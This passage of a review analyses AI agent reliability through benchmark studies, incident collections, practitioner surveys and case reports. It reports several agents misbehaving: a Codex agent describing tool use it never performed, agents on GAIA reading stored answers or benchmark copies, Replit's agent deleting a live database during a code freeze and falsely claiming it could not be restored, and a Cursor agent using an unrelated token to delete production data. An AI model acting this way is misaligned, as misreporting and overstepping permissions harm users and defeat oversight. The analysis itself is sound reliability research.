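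The protocol runs each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allows it. The agents then try five rewordings of each task, written by GPT-4o. In a third test, software makes tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2. A fourth test changes the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100, and an LLM judge checks for broken rules.

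Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as (2p − 1)². According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the group publishes its results, this formula replaced one that mistakenly gave a zero to every task with mixed results. Consistency scores from the original preprint, announced in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, therefore can't be compared with the current ones.

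Even the corrected formula makes an agent look more consistent than it is when there are few runs. With K runs per task, the average score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time (p = 0.5) should score 0, but it averages 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

### Consistent success and consistent failure

Surprisingly, the study found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. The results for three models on τ-bench suggest a simpler reason. The figures come from Princeton's *Agent* and *taubench airline* pages for GPT-5.5, its *taubench airline* page for GPT-5.2, and its *Claude 3 Haiku* page.

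| Model (release) | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks always right | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |

The last three columns are calculated from the first two, assuming three runs per task rather than five. Three runs of 26 tasks give 78 results, and 62 successes out of 78 is 79.5%. Five runs would give 130 results, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that percentage. The consistency scores also fit three runs. A task with one or two successes in three runs scores 1/9, and 21 tasks at 1 plus five at 1/9 average 0.829. The same check works for the other two models.

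Claude 3 Haiku was almost as consistent as GPT-5.5 because it failed most tasks every time. The difference in their outcome consistency comes entirely from two of the 26 tasks, which is too few to rank the models by. But on pass^3, the share of tasks a model gets right in all three runs, GPT-5.5 scored about 70% and Claude 3 Haiku between 4% and 12%.

GPT-5.5's failures were also concentrated in certain tasks. If it had succeeded 79.5% of the time on every task, its pass^3 would have been only about 50%. So an airline using this agent could expect to find many of its problems by testing each kind of request a few times.

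On GAIA, the same model was right 62.8% of the time, and its overall consistency score was 0.61, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench. This score also covers the steps the model took and the resources it used. Rabanser and colleagues think the more structured tasks of τ-bench may make consistent behaviour easier. An airline agent has only a few tools and a fixed database, while an agent searching the web can take a different route each time. On both benchmarks, the agents tended to use similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. This matters little to a customer who gets the right refund, but it makes the agent's actions harder for the company to audit.

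### Broken tools and reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents coped better with broken tools than with reworded requests. Across the 15 agents on the Princeton tracker, robustness scores average 0.97 for tool faults, 0.95 for changed data formats and 0.86 for rewording. All 15 scored lower on rewording than on tool faults.

The test of tool faults was mild, though. In the published code, a fault doesn't go straight to the agent. The software first retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees a failure only if all three retries fail, which happens in

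0.2 · 0.7 · 0.5 · 0.3 = 2.1%

of calls. If the experiment ran as the code is printed, an agent that made ten tool calls would have seen no fault in about 81% of its runs. Most of the faults were also easy to recognise, such as timeouts and error messages. Only a tenth of them returned incomplete, malformed or empty data. An agent that reads "connection refused" knows that it has to try again, but a customer record with half its orders missing can look complete. The near-perfect scores show that agents can handle occasional obvious faults. They reveal little about silent ones.

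The rewordings were harder than ordinary paraphrases, because GPT-4o was told to write like real people, with typing errors, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. Rabanser and colleagues describe only one filter, which removed formatting debris and very short texts, so it seems nobody systematically checked that the meaning stayed the same. In one of their examples, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became a question about the population of Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Other rewordings may have accidentally made tasks harder.

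GPT-5.2's rewording score of 0.872 on τ-bench is consistent with a fall from 47 successes to 41. GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku both scored 1.000, which means only that they succeeded at least as often after the rewording as before it. Several models had larger losses on GAIA. An agent that slightly misreads a request on τ-bench usually still takes one of a few valid actions, but on GAIA the same mistake can lead it to run a different web search.

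An agent in use may face several of these problems at once, such as a badly worded request and a slow payment tool. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes a test that combines repeated runs, rewordings and tool faults. It borrows from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds.

Customers differ in personality as well as wording. Agarwal and colleagues at PayPal tested a support agent by having simulated customers with different personalities bring it the same tasks. On one task, the agent succeeded on every attempt with some personalities and on half its attempts with others. But the experiment had only 19 conversations, so a single failure could account for that gap.

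Their tool for finding where a task goes wrong may be more useful. It saves the state of the simulation at each point the agent has to pass, then restarts the agent from there, eight times by default. Without any interference, the lowest success rate from any of these points was three in eight. A shop could use this to learn, for instance, that its agent usually finds the right order but often goes wrong when calculating a partial refund.

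### How much agents have improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The overall score is the average of an agent's scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The table compares the agents with the highest and lowest overall scores on the Princeton tracker.

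| | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 16.7% |
| Overall reliability | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Consistency | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Robustness | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.84 | 0.43 |

The overall score could hardly have risen as fast as accuracy. Robustness had almost no room to rise, because even the worst agent already scored 0.92. Consistency can fall as an agent improves. For example, an agent that goes from always failing to succeeding half the time drops from 1 to 0 on outcome consistency.

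More than three quarters of the gap in overall reliability comes from predictability, which has the opposite problem, because it rises almost automatically with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues measure it with the Brier score,

1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the agent's stated confidence, and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that claims 90% confidence every time scores 0.35 if it succeeds on 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeds on 80%. It has learned nothing about which tasks it will fail.

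The study therefore gives good evidence that agents still behave inconsistently, but its finding of "small improvements in reliability" depends heavily on the choice of score. The agents improved a great deal on τ-bench when measured by pass^k. A shop that wants every refund to be right should look at pass^k first, because it counts only repeated success.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They agree that this would be unnecessary for an agent with 100% accuracy, but say that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

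The tracker supports this last point. Two agents were right about 50% of the time, but one had an outcome consistency of 0.67 and the other 0.55. The argument about harder benchmarks is less convincing for a particular business, because a task like refunding a broken kettle doesn't get harder over time. An agent could become accurate enough at that task for the objection to hold there, even if agents still struggled with GAIA.

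### Knowing when to ask for help

The shop could tolerate an unreliable agent if the agent flagged the cases it was likely to get wrong. To measure how well agents can do this, Rabanser and colleagues pair every success with every failure and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Random confidence scores would give 0.5. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.411, GPT-5.2 scored 0.567 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.720.

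They also tested whether accuracy rose if an agent skipped the tasks it was least sure about. For most models on τ-bench, this worked no better than skipping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. Recent models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but the shop can't use that estimate to decide which refund to check.

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations on τ-bench for all the models. The LLM judge found at least one broken rule in about 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's runs and 6% of GPT-5.5's. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be unreliable. They also note that they tested only one agent design for each benchmark, and that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy.

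An agent's tools can also let it cheat on a test. In the GAIA set-up, each question was stored with its correct answer in a file that the agent could open. Some agents went straight to websites with copies of the benchmark. The group fixed both problems before producing the final results, but other tests of agents with web access may have similar leaks.

### Adding numbers for a long time

GAIA and τ-bench tasks differ in many ways besides length, so results on them don't isolate the effect of length on an agent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task in which only the number of steps changes. The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds that number to a running total, so it needs no outside knowledge and no plan of its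 own. If "drive" stands for 12 and "adult" for −40, the correct totals after those two words are 12 and −28.

They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts by turn 15. A model with constant accuracy would fail that often if it were right on at most about 95.5% of turns, well below Qwen3-32B's near-perfect accuracy on the first turn.

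The models could look up numbers or add two numbers almost perfectly when each task was given on its own. Keeping a running total was harder, and doing so while also looking up the numbers was harder still. So a team that tests each skill separately may greatly overestimate how well an agent will combine them.

Sinha and colleagues use the series formula to show how small gains per step can add up. If every step succeeds with probability p and no mistake can be undone, the number of steps an agent can complete with overall success rate s is

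H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. With 99.5% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and with 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete half the time. The table shows the accuracy per step that each doubling requires.

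| Steps completed half the time | Accuracy needed per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70.7% |
| 4 | 84.1% |
| 8 | 91.7% |
| 16 | 95.8% |
| 64 | 98.9% |
| 128 | 99.5% |

The first doubling of task length requires a gain of more than 20 percentage points in single-step accuracy, and the last requires about half a point. By then, progress would seem to have almost stopped on a test of single steps even though the agent could handle tasks twice as long as before, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

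Larger models lasted longer in the experiment, but reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words in one turn and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. With reasoning, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the formula, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and the task is so simple that later models may well do far better.

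The formula fits this task in one respect, because one wrong total normally makes all the later ones wrong. But it also assumes that p is constant.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Even in this simple task, p isn't constant. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake didn't make later turns count as wrong. The models' accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

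The growing text might have made each turn harder, or the models might have been influenced by their own earlier mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the answers in the first 99 turns was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

When the history was completely correct, the smaller models did somewhat worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone had some effect. The largest models stayed almost perfect. But accuracy fell further in all of these models as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, and greater size didn't help. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

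Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training by reward may have taught them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, which may have led them to approach each turn afresh. Telling models to check their previous answers was less effective. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks lengthened the conversation, so the models ran out of space sooner.

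Showing the model only the most recent turns also reduced the effect. This works well for a running total, because the latest total contains everything the model needs. But the refund agent can't drop the beginning of a conversation, because that is where the customer gave the order number. The shop could still start a new conversation for each customer and remove failed attempts from the history once the agent has recovered from them.

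To see whether real agents have the same problem, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on an online shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks in a simulated home. In one case, an agent kept rephrasing the same search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may also repeat itself because it fails to produce a better plan. Sinha and colleagues also point out that whether a step in such a task was correct is often a matter of opinion. Only the experiment with rewritten histories shows that earlier mistakes cause later ones.

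### Is the failure rate constant?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. It then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a simple model might explain such results. An agent would have the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If h is the length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

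P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula that Sinha and colleagues use, with minutes in place of steps. It gives a prediction that is easy to check, because the ratio of the 80% length to the 50% length must be the same for every model:

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

Using its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed on 50% of tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% of tasks that take 27 minutes. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, as Ord's model assumes, the same 50% estimate would imply 80% success at 93 minutes and about 94% at 27 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore failed more often on short tasks than Ord's model would predict from its results on long ones.

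Self-conditioning can't explain this, because it should raise the ratio above 0.32. If mistakes accumulate, the failure rate rises during a task, so short tasks become relatively safe.

Differences in difficulty are a better explanation, as in the earlier example of easy and hard 100-step tasks. Suppose the model can't do 16% of the tasks at every length, and fails on the rest at a constant rate. The ratio is then 0.09, as METR found. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't prove that 16% is right. Sinha and colleagues kept the difficulty of every step the same, so they could see the failure rate rise. METR's tasks vary in difficulty as well as length, which can hide such a rise.

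METR's two lengths are also weaker evidence than they look. METR fits a single S-shaped curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time to all the results, and reads both lengths off it rather than measuring each directly. The ratio of the two lengths depends only on the curve's steepness, so a few unexpected failures on short tasks could change the ratio considerably. A fairer test of Ord's model would fit his curve and METR's to the same raw results and compare how well each matches them.

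The choice of curve matters even more for a business that can't accept one failure in five. At a 99% success rate, Ord's model would give Claude Opus 4.5 a task length of about four minutes, while METR's curve, extended to that rate, would give about seven seconds. Neither number was measured, so a shop that needs 99% has to test the agent on its own refunds.

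## Incident collections and surveys of practitioners

Benchmarks show how agents fail on tasks researchers have chosen. To learn which component fails most in deployed systems, researchers collect records of failures, label each with a cause and count the labels. Their answers differ widely, partly because each group could count only the failures somebody had noticed and written down. Most groups also don't know how many requests succeeded, so they can give a component's share of the recorded failures but not how often it fails.

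Labelling takes judgment. Researchers usually check it by having two people label the same records independently and calculating Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of records on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### Servers and home installations

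Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. The inference engine, the program that loads a model and computes its answers, caused 60% of them. Faulty infrastructure caused 20%, wrong model settings 16%, and operational problems such as badly set alarms 4%. If an incident had several causes, the engineers counted the one that came first in its summary. A second labelling of 31 incidents gave a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89, or about 29 matching labels if the four causes were as common in this sample as in the full set.

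Timeouts made up 40% of the engine failures, and exhausted resources another 29%. In some cases the engine finished its answer after the software in front of it had stopped waiting. The refund assistant would have received nothing in such a case.

All 156 incidents came with an HTTP error code, the number a web server returns when a request fails. A fluent but wrong refund decision normally comes with code 200, which means success, so this collection would not include it. Only about five of the incidents involved invalid output. The 60% therefore describes which part of the platform stalls or crashes, not how often the models were wrong.

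People who run open models on their own machines have different problems. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 705 confirmed failures, drawn from 5,302 GitHub reports about the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. Two people labelled each failure, with agreement (kappa) above 0.92. Crashes made up 61% of the failures and incorrect output 34%. In the rest, the program hung or ran too slowly.

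The environment, meaning the libraries, drivers and hardware around the model, caused 320 of the 705 failures, more than any other group of causes. (The paper gives this share as 45.7%, but it is 45.4%.) Users' settings and coding mistakes caused about a quarter. One user crashed a compressed model by setting the temperature very low, which made the softmax calculation overflow. Developers who lower the temperature to make a system more dependable may not expect a crash.

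Yu and colleagues traced all 239 cases of incorrect output to the environment, the settings, the data or a bug in the code. Their list of causes has no entry for a correctly installed model that gives a wrong answer, so the list partly determines their conclusion that the main reliability problems don't come from flaws in the models. A company that rents its model would avoid most of these installation problems but still get wrong answers.

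### Agent frameworks

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code for running the loop, calling tools and storing the conversation. For *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,669 bug reports from five frameworks, covering January 2023 to March 2026. Five experts labelled every report. In 76% of them, the symptom was that the software did the wrong thing. About a quarter of the causes involved APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another.

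Zhu and colleagues also sorted the bugs by stage of an agent's life, and 92% fell into one stage. That stage includes reasoning, making decisions, calling tools and completing the task. This is nearly everything the refund agent does, so the figure doesn't help much in locating faults.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) attributes 79 faults, about 22% of its sample, to "dependency drift", in which software that a framework relies on changes separately from the framework. Unstable external services caused only 3.3%. In one case, users couldn't install the CrewAI framework on Windows because it required a library that didn't support Windows. This kind of fault stops the program at once for everyone affected, and a developer can fix it for good, so it differs greatly from input sensitivity, where a model might approve one wording of a complaint and escalate another.

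Some studies exclude, almost by definition, failures that the software's maintainers can't fix. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) covers 409 bugs, all with a confirmed fix in the framework's core code. Its sample therefore can't include cases where a model ignores an instruction and the maintainers can do nothing about it.

### When the model's reply trips the code

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked for failures that require both an unexpected reply from the model and surrounding code that handles it badly. They examined 3,037 much-discussed reports from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI, and found 255 such failures. Two researchers developed the labels together on a small sample and then divided up the other 95%, so most reports initially had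 only one labeller, though the researchers discussed uncertain cases.

| Project | Silent errors | Crashes | Other symptoms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 56 | 2 | 24 | 82 |
| Gemini-CLI | 33 | 23 | 34 | 90 |
| LangChain | 5 | 37 | 5 | 47 |
| CrewAI | 14 | 9 | 13 | 36 |
| All four | 108 | 71 | 76 | 255 |

In a silent error, the agent appears to work normally but the result is wrong. One Codex user received a detailed report that the agent had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. The agent had no permission to use those tools, and the log contained no such calls. The user could discover the error only by comparing the report with the log.

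By contrast, a LangChain user had a failure that nobody could mistake for a completed task. The model answered with a friendly greeting instead of the format the framework expected, and the program stopped with an error.

The same odd reply can therefore crash one program and cause a silent error in another. If the refund model again writes "I would approve this", code that accepts only three exact words can raise an error. Code that treats everything except "approve" as a denial will refuse the refund, and the shop may never find out. A shop that can't prevent bad replies should at least make its code stop when it receives one.

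The contrast between Codex and LangChain may partly come from the sampling. To be included, a LangChain report needed both a linked code change and comments from at least three other people, while a Codex report needed only one of the two. Crashes may be easier to fix than vaguely described wrong results, so requiring a code change would favour crashes in the LangChain sample.

### Teams of agents

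Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents work together, for instance as the "CEO" and "programmer" of an imaginary software company. The study's 1,642 records come from benchmark tasks in programming, mathematics and general assistance, not from companies' daily work. One advantage is that the software recorded every run, so no user had to notice a failure and report it.

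Six experts read 150 records and developed a list of 14 types of failure in three groups:

- System design problems made up 44% of the labelled failures. They include repeating a step (15.7%), not noticing that the task is finished (12.4%) and ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%).
- Misunderstandings between agents made up 32%. The largest type, at 13.2%, was an action that didn't match the agent's own reasoning.
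- Poor checking made up 24%, which includes stopping too early, not checking the result and checking it wrongly.

Three experts reached a kappa of 0.88, but they labelled only 15 records, in three rounds of five, and revised the definitions between rounds. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, about one in six of its labels was wrong when checked against theirs, and its kappa with them was 0.77. The percentages for each failure type are accurate enough to show that no single type dominates, but not to rank types a point or two apart.

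The names of the groups also imply causes that the labels can't establish. If an agent ignores the task's requirements, the instructions may have been unclear or the model may have been too weak to follow them. An experiment by Cemri and colleagues gives better evidence that design matters. When they improved the description of the agents' roles in one system and kept the same model, the system's success rate rose by 9.4%.

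A common type of failure may also do little harm. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same list of failure types to both successful and failed runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so repetition may often just be part of searching for an answer. Checking errors appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. They distinguish failed runs from successful ones much better, though partly because an agent that approves a bad result has both made a checking error and failed the task.

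*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Most of the problems were in correcting errors and reaching a decision, and many failures appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. This fits the warning by Reid and colleagues that agents accept each other's mistakes. But a sample of failed runs can't show how many mistakes the discussion corrected.

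Even with a full record of a run, it is hard to tell which agent was responsible for a failure. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tests automatic methods for finding the responsible agent and the decisive step. In one set of tests, the methods named the correct agent 52% to 69% of the time and the correct step 23% to 38% of the time. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that LLM judges can disagree about what went wrong even when they receive the same output and the same correct answer. Teams that use a language model to explain their software's failures should treat the resulting statistics as rough.

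### Silent degradation

The collection closest to the refund assistant's design is also the least trustworthy. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, gathered 150 incidents from systems with several AI components, 97 from public records of open-source projects and 53 from unnamed companies. They sorted the incidents into 23 types and five groups, according to where the failure began: retrieval (25%), text generation (21%), tools (19%), orchestration (control of the other components, 19%), and data exchange between components (16%). They report a kappa of 0.84, measured after two rounds of settling disagreements.

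According to Paul and Nandy, 51% of the incidents involved silent degradation, in which the system passes all its health checks but its answers get worse. People took 4.2 days on average to detect these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one example, a company rebuilt its document index with a new model for measuring similarity but kept the old model for customers' queries. The retriever still returned the usual number of documents, but most were no longer relevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Nobody noticed until a user complained nine days later.

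The mechanism is plausible, and a shop could easily make the same mistake with its policy documents. The 4.2-day average may well be too short for silent failures as a whole, because it covers only the ones that somebody eventually found.

The numbers are hard to trust, however. Outsiders can't check the 53 company incidents. Paul and Nandy also put 22% of incidents in a group whose outputs had the right format but the wrong meaning, an error that health checks can't detect. By their definitions, nearly all of these should also count as silent degradation, yet they say only 11% of incidents belonged to more than one group.

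Another of their stories can't be right as told. A confidence threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when it was passed from a Python program to a TypeScript program, failed a test for exact equality, and made the system lose 23% of its results. Both languages normally store such numbers in double precision, where neighbouring values near 0.85 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The two numbers differ by a tenth of that and round to the same stored value, so they would have passed the test.

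### Circuit breakers and typed interfaces

Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components, deliberately caused each of their 23 types of failure, and ran each scenario 100 times with and without remedies.

One remedy was the circuit breaker, which stops calls to a component that keeps failing. In their version, it opens after five failures within 30 seconds, and for the next 30 seconds the other components receive a prepared response instead of waiting. If the shop's payment service broke down, the assistant could tell customers that their refunds would be late. Circuit breakers reduced the average number of components that a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. They limit the damage from a failed component but don't make that component more reliable. To react to a wrong answer that looks like a success, a circuit breaker also needs some measure of the answer's quality.

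Typed interfaces make each component declare what kind of data it accepts, and the software checks this whenever data passes between components. The refund tool might accept only a positive amount and an existing order number. Paul and Nandy report that typed interfaces eliminated 92% of failures in the exchange of data. But about a fifth of the incidents in that group happened because a system had reached its request limit, which type checks can't prevent. Type checks also can't detect that the model chose the wrong order if that order exists.

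The average time to recover was 28.7 minutes in a system with only basic monitoring and 8.4 minutes with three or more remedies in place. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that they didn't compare their remedies with waiting and retrying after an error, which many companies already do. They also tested only one system, outside real use, and caused the same types of failure that the remedies were meant to address. The experiment shows that circuit breakers can contain a fault, but the percentages are unlikely to carry over to another system.

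### Failures that nobody records

The conditions for entering each collection go a long way towards explaining its results.

| Collection | Largest group it found | What a failure needed in order to count |
|---|---|---|
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Inference engine, 60% | A high severity rating from the platform's operators |
| Yu and colleagues | Environment, 45% | A user's report on the model's GitHub page and a confirmed fault |
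| Zhu and colleagues | Software does the wrong thing, 76% | A developer's report and the label "bug" |
| Chen and colleagues | Silent errors, 42% | A much-discussed report and an unexpected reply from the model |
| Cemri and colleagues | System design, 44% | A benchmark run in which the labelling model saw a failure |
| Paul and Nandy | Retrieval, 25% | A known cause, and either harm to users or an alarm |

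If f_i is the number of times component i fails and d_i is the chance that somebody notices and records such a failure, then the component's expected share of the records is about

f_i · d_i / (f_1 · d_1 + f_2 · d_2 + … + f_n · d_n)

In the earlier calculation for the refund assistant, the model made 1,862 wrong decisions in 10,000 requests, and the payment tool failed 74 times. If the payment tool logged every error but people noticed only one in fifty of the model's wrong decisions, the shop's records would list 74 failures of the payment tool and about 37 of the model, even though the model failed about 25 times as often.

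The recorded decisions would be unrepresentative too, because customers who are wrongly refused a refund have a reason to complain and those wrongly given one usually don't. A shop that relied on complaints could conclude that its assistant was too strict and make it more lenient, even if the assistant was already refunding too much.

The shop can avoid this by having its staff check a random sample of all decisions. If they checked 300 and found 60 wrong, the shop could estimate the model's failure rate at 20% without relying on complaints. None of the collections from real use offers such an estimate.

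### What builders say and do

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents how they deal with unreliability. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents already in use or in a pilot phase. Participants could skip questions, so many of the results come from fewer people.

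Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes ten independent steps without an error 90% of the time, far more often than it completes the 100 steps in the earlier example. A person who reviews the work every ten steps can correct any mistake they notice before the agent builds on it.

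The interviewed teams also limited their agents in other ways. Sixteen of the 20 used workflows with a fixed structure. One team's agent investigated technical faults and wrote reports for engineers but couldn't change the running system. Other teams first tested the agent's changes in a separate environment. One team kept using older models because new ones broke its existing workflows, so better benchmark scores didn't guarantee an improvement.

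People also did much of the checking. Of the 31 respondents to the question about evaluation, 74% relied on human review, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules, with many combining these methods. All the interviewed teams that used an LLM judge also had people review its work, and some had experts check a random sample of the answers that the judge had rated with high confidence. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected results and relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring.

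Pan and colleagues call reliability the top challenge in development. The survey supports this only loosely, because the category that 38% of respondents ranked first, "core technical performance", also includes robustness and the ability to serve more users. The interviews are more specific. Seven teams lacked adequate tests, five saw more errors as tasks became more complex, and five had trouble connecting agents to older systems with strict security or compliance rules.

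The participants came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events for people who build agents, and the main results exclude projects that never reached a pilot. In the full survey, prototypes ran for many more steps than agents in use. Teams may shorten their agents' tasks before launch, or agents with long tasks may never launch. Either way, builders avoid many of the designs they expect to fail, so failures of those designs are rare in records from real use. The agents that served outside customers often followed fixed sequences of actions and needed human approval at critical steps. A shop that lets its agent pay refunds without approval can't expect the same results.

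## Case reports of failures in deployed products

Someone who writes up a single failure can trace it from the first request to the damage and point to each check that didn't stop it. A case report can prove that a failure is possible but, like the incident collections, it can't show how often it happens. People are more likely to write about a deleted database than about a slightly worse answer. Usually only the company that ran the software has the full logs, so outsiders often have to rely on its account of the cause.

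### An instruction in place of a permission limit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit that writes software from customers' descriptions. According to SaaStr, the community Lemkin founded for people who work in business software, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin had told it to change nothing during a "code freeze", and had given eleven of his warnings in capital letters.

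The warnings were only text in the model's input, so they could make a deletion less likely but couldn't prevent one. Replit used the same database for testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised, and SaaStr says users had no way to enforce a freeze.

A permission limit works differently, because ordinary software refuses the action whatever the model writes. Data disappears only if the model attempts a deletion and the system allows it:

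P(deletion) = P(attempt) · P(allowed, given an attempt)

With a shared database, the data's safety depended entirely on the model. Suppose an agent breaks the freeze in one action out of a thousand, independently each time. Over 1,000 actions, it has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once. Stronger warnings might reduce that chance, but they hardly matter if the agent can't reach the live database at all.

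Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that he announced separate databases for development and live data, better ways to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's documentation now says that the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses the live one. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

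The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he then restored it himself. The Stack dismissed the affair as "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup" and criticised him for believing the agent. SaaStr attributes the agent's mistake to its lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. An agent's statement about a backup is model output like any other, so trying the backup is a better test than asking the agent.

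The same caution applies to the agent's explanation that it deleted the data because it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. When a model is asked to explain an action, it generates a plausible explanation that may have little to do with what caused the action. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and, according to NDTV, promised an investigation. The customer and the company agree on the deletion and the missing separation, but what caused the agent to delete the data remains unknown.

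### A permission that was too broad

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for tests, it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

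To do so, the agent searched for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deletions.

Five safeguards might have prevented the loss, and each had a gap.

| Safeguard | Gap |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The agent ran a destructive command that nobody had requested |
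| Limits on the token | The token allowed every operation, including deletion |
| Confirmation | Railway's API didn't ask for any |
| Undo | Deletions on Railway's website were reversible for 48 hours, but those through the API were not |
| Backup | Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume |

The rule that the agent later quoted forbids destructive "git commands", which change the stored history of a program's code. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the model had to infer from the rule's purpose that it also covered this case. People who write prohibitions have to think of every dangerous action or trust the model to generalise. If the token had allowed only changes to web addresses, Crane wouldn't have had to think of volumes.

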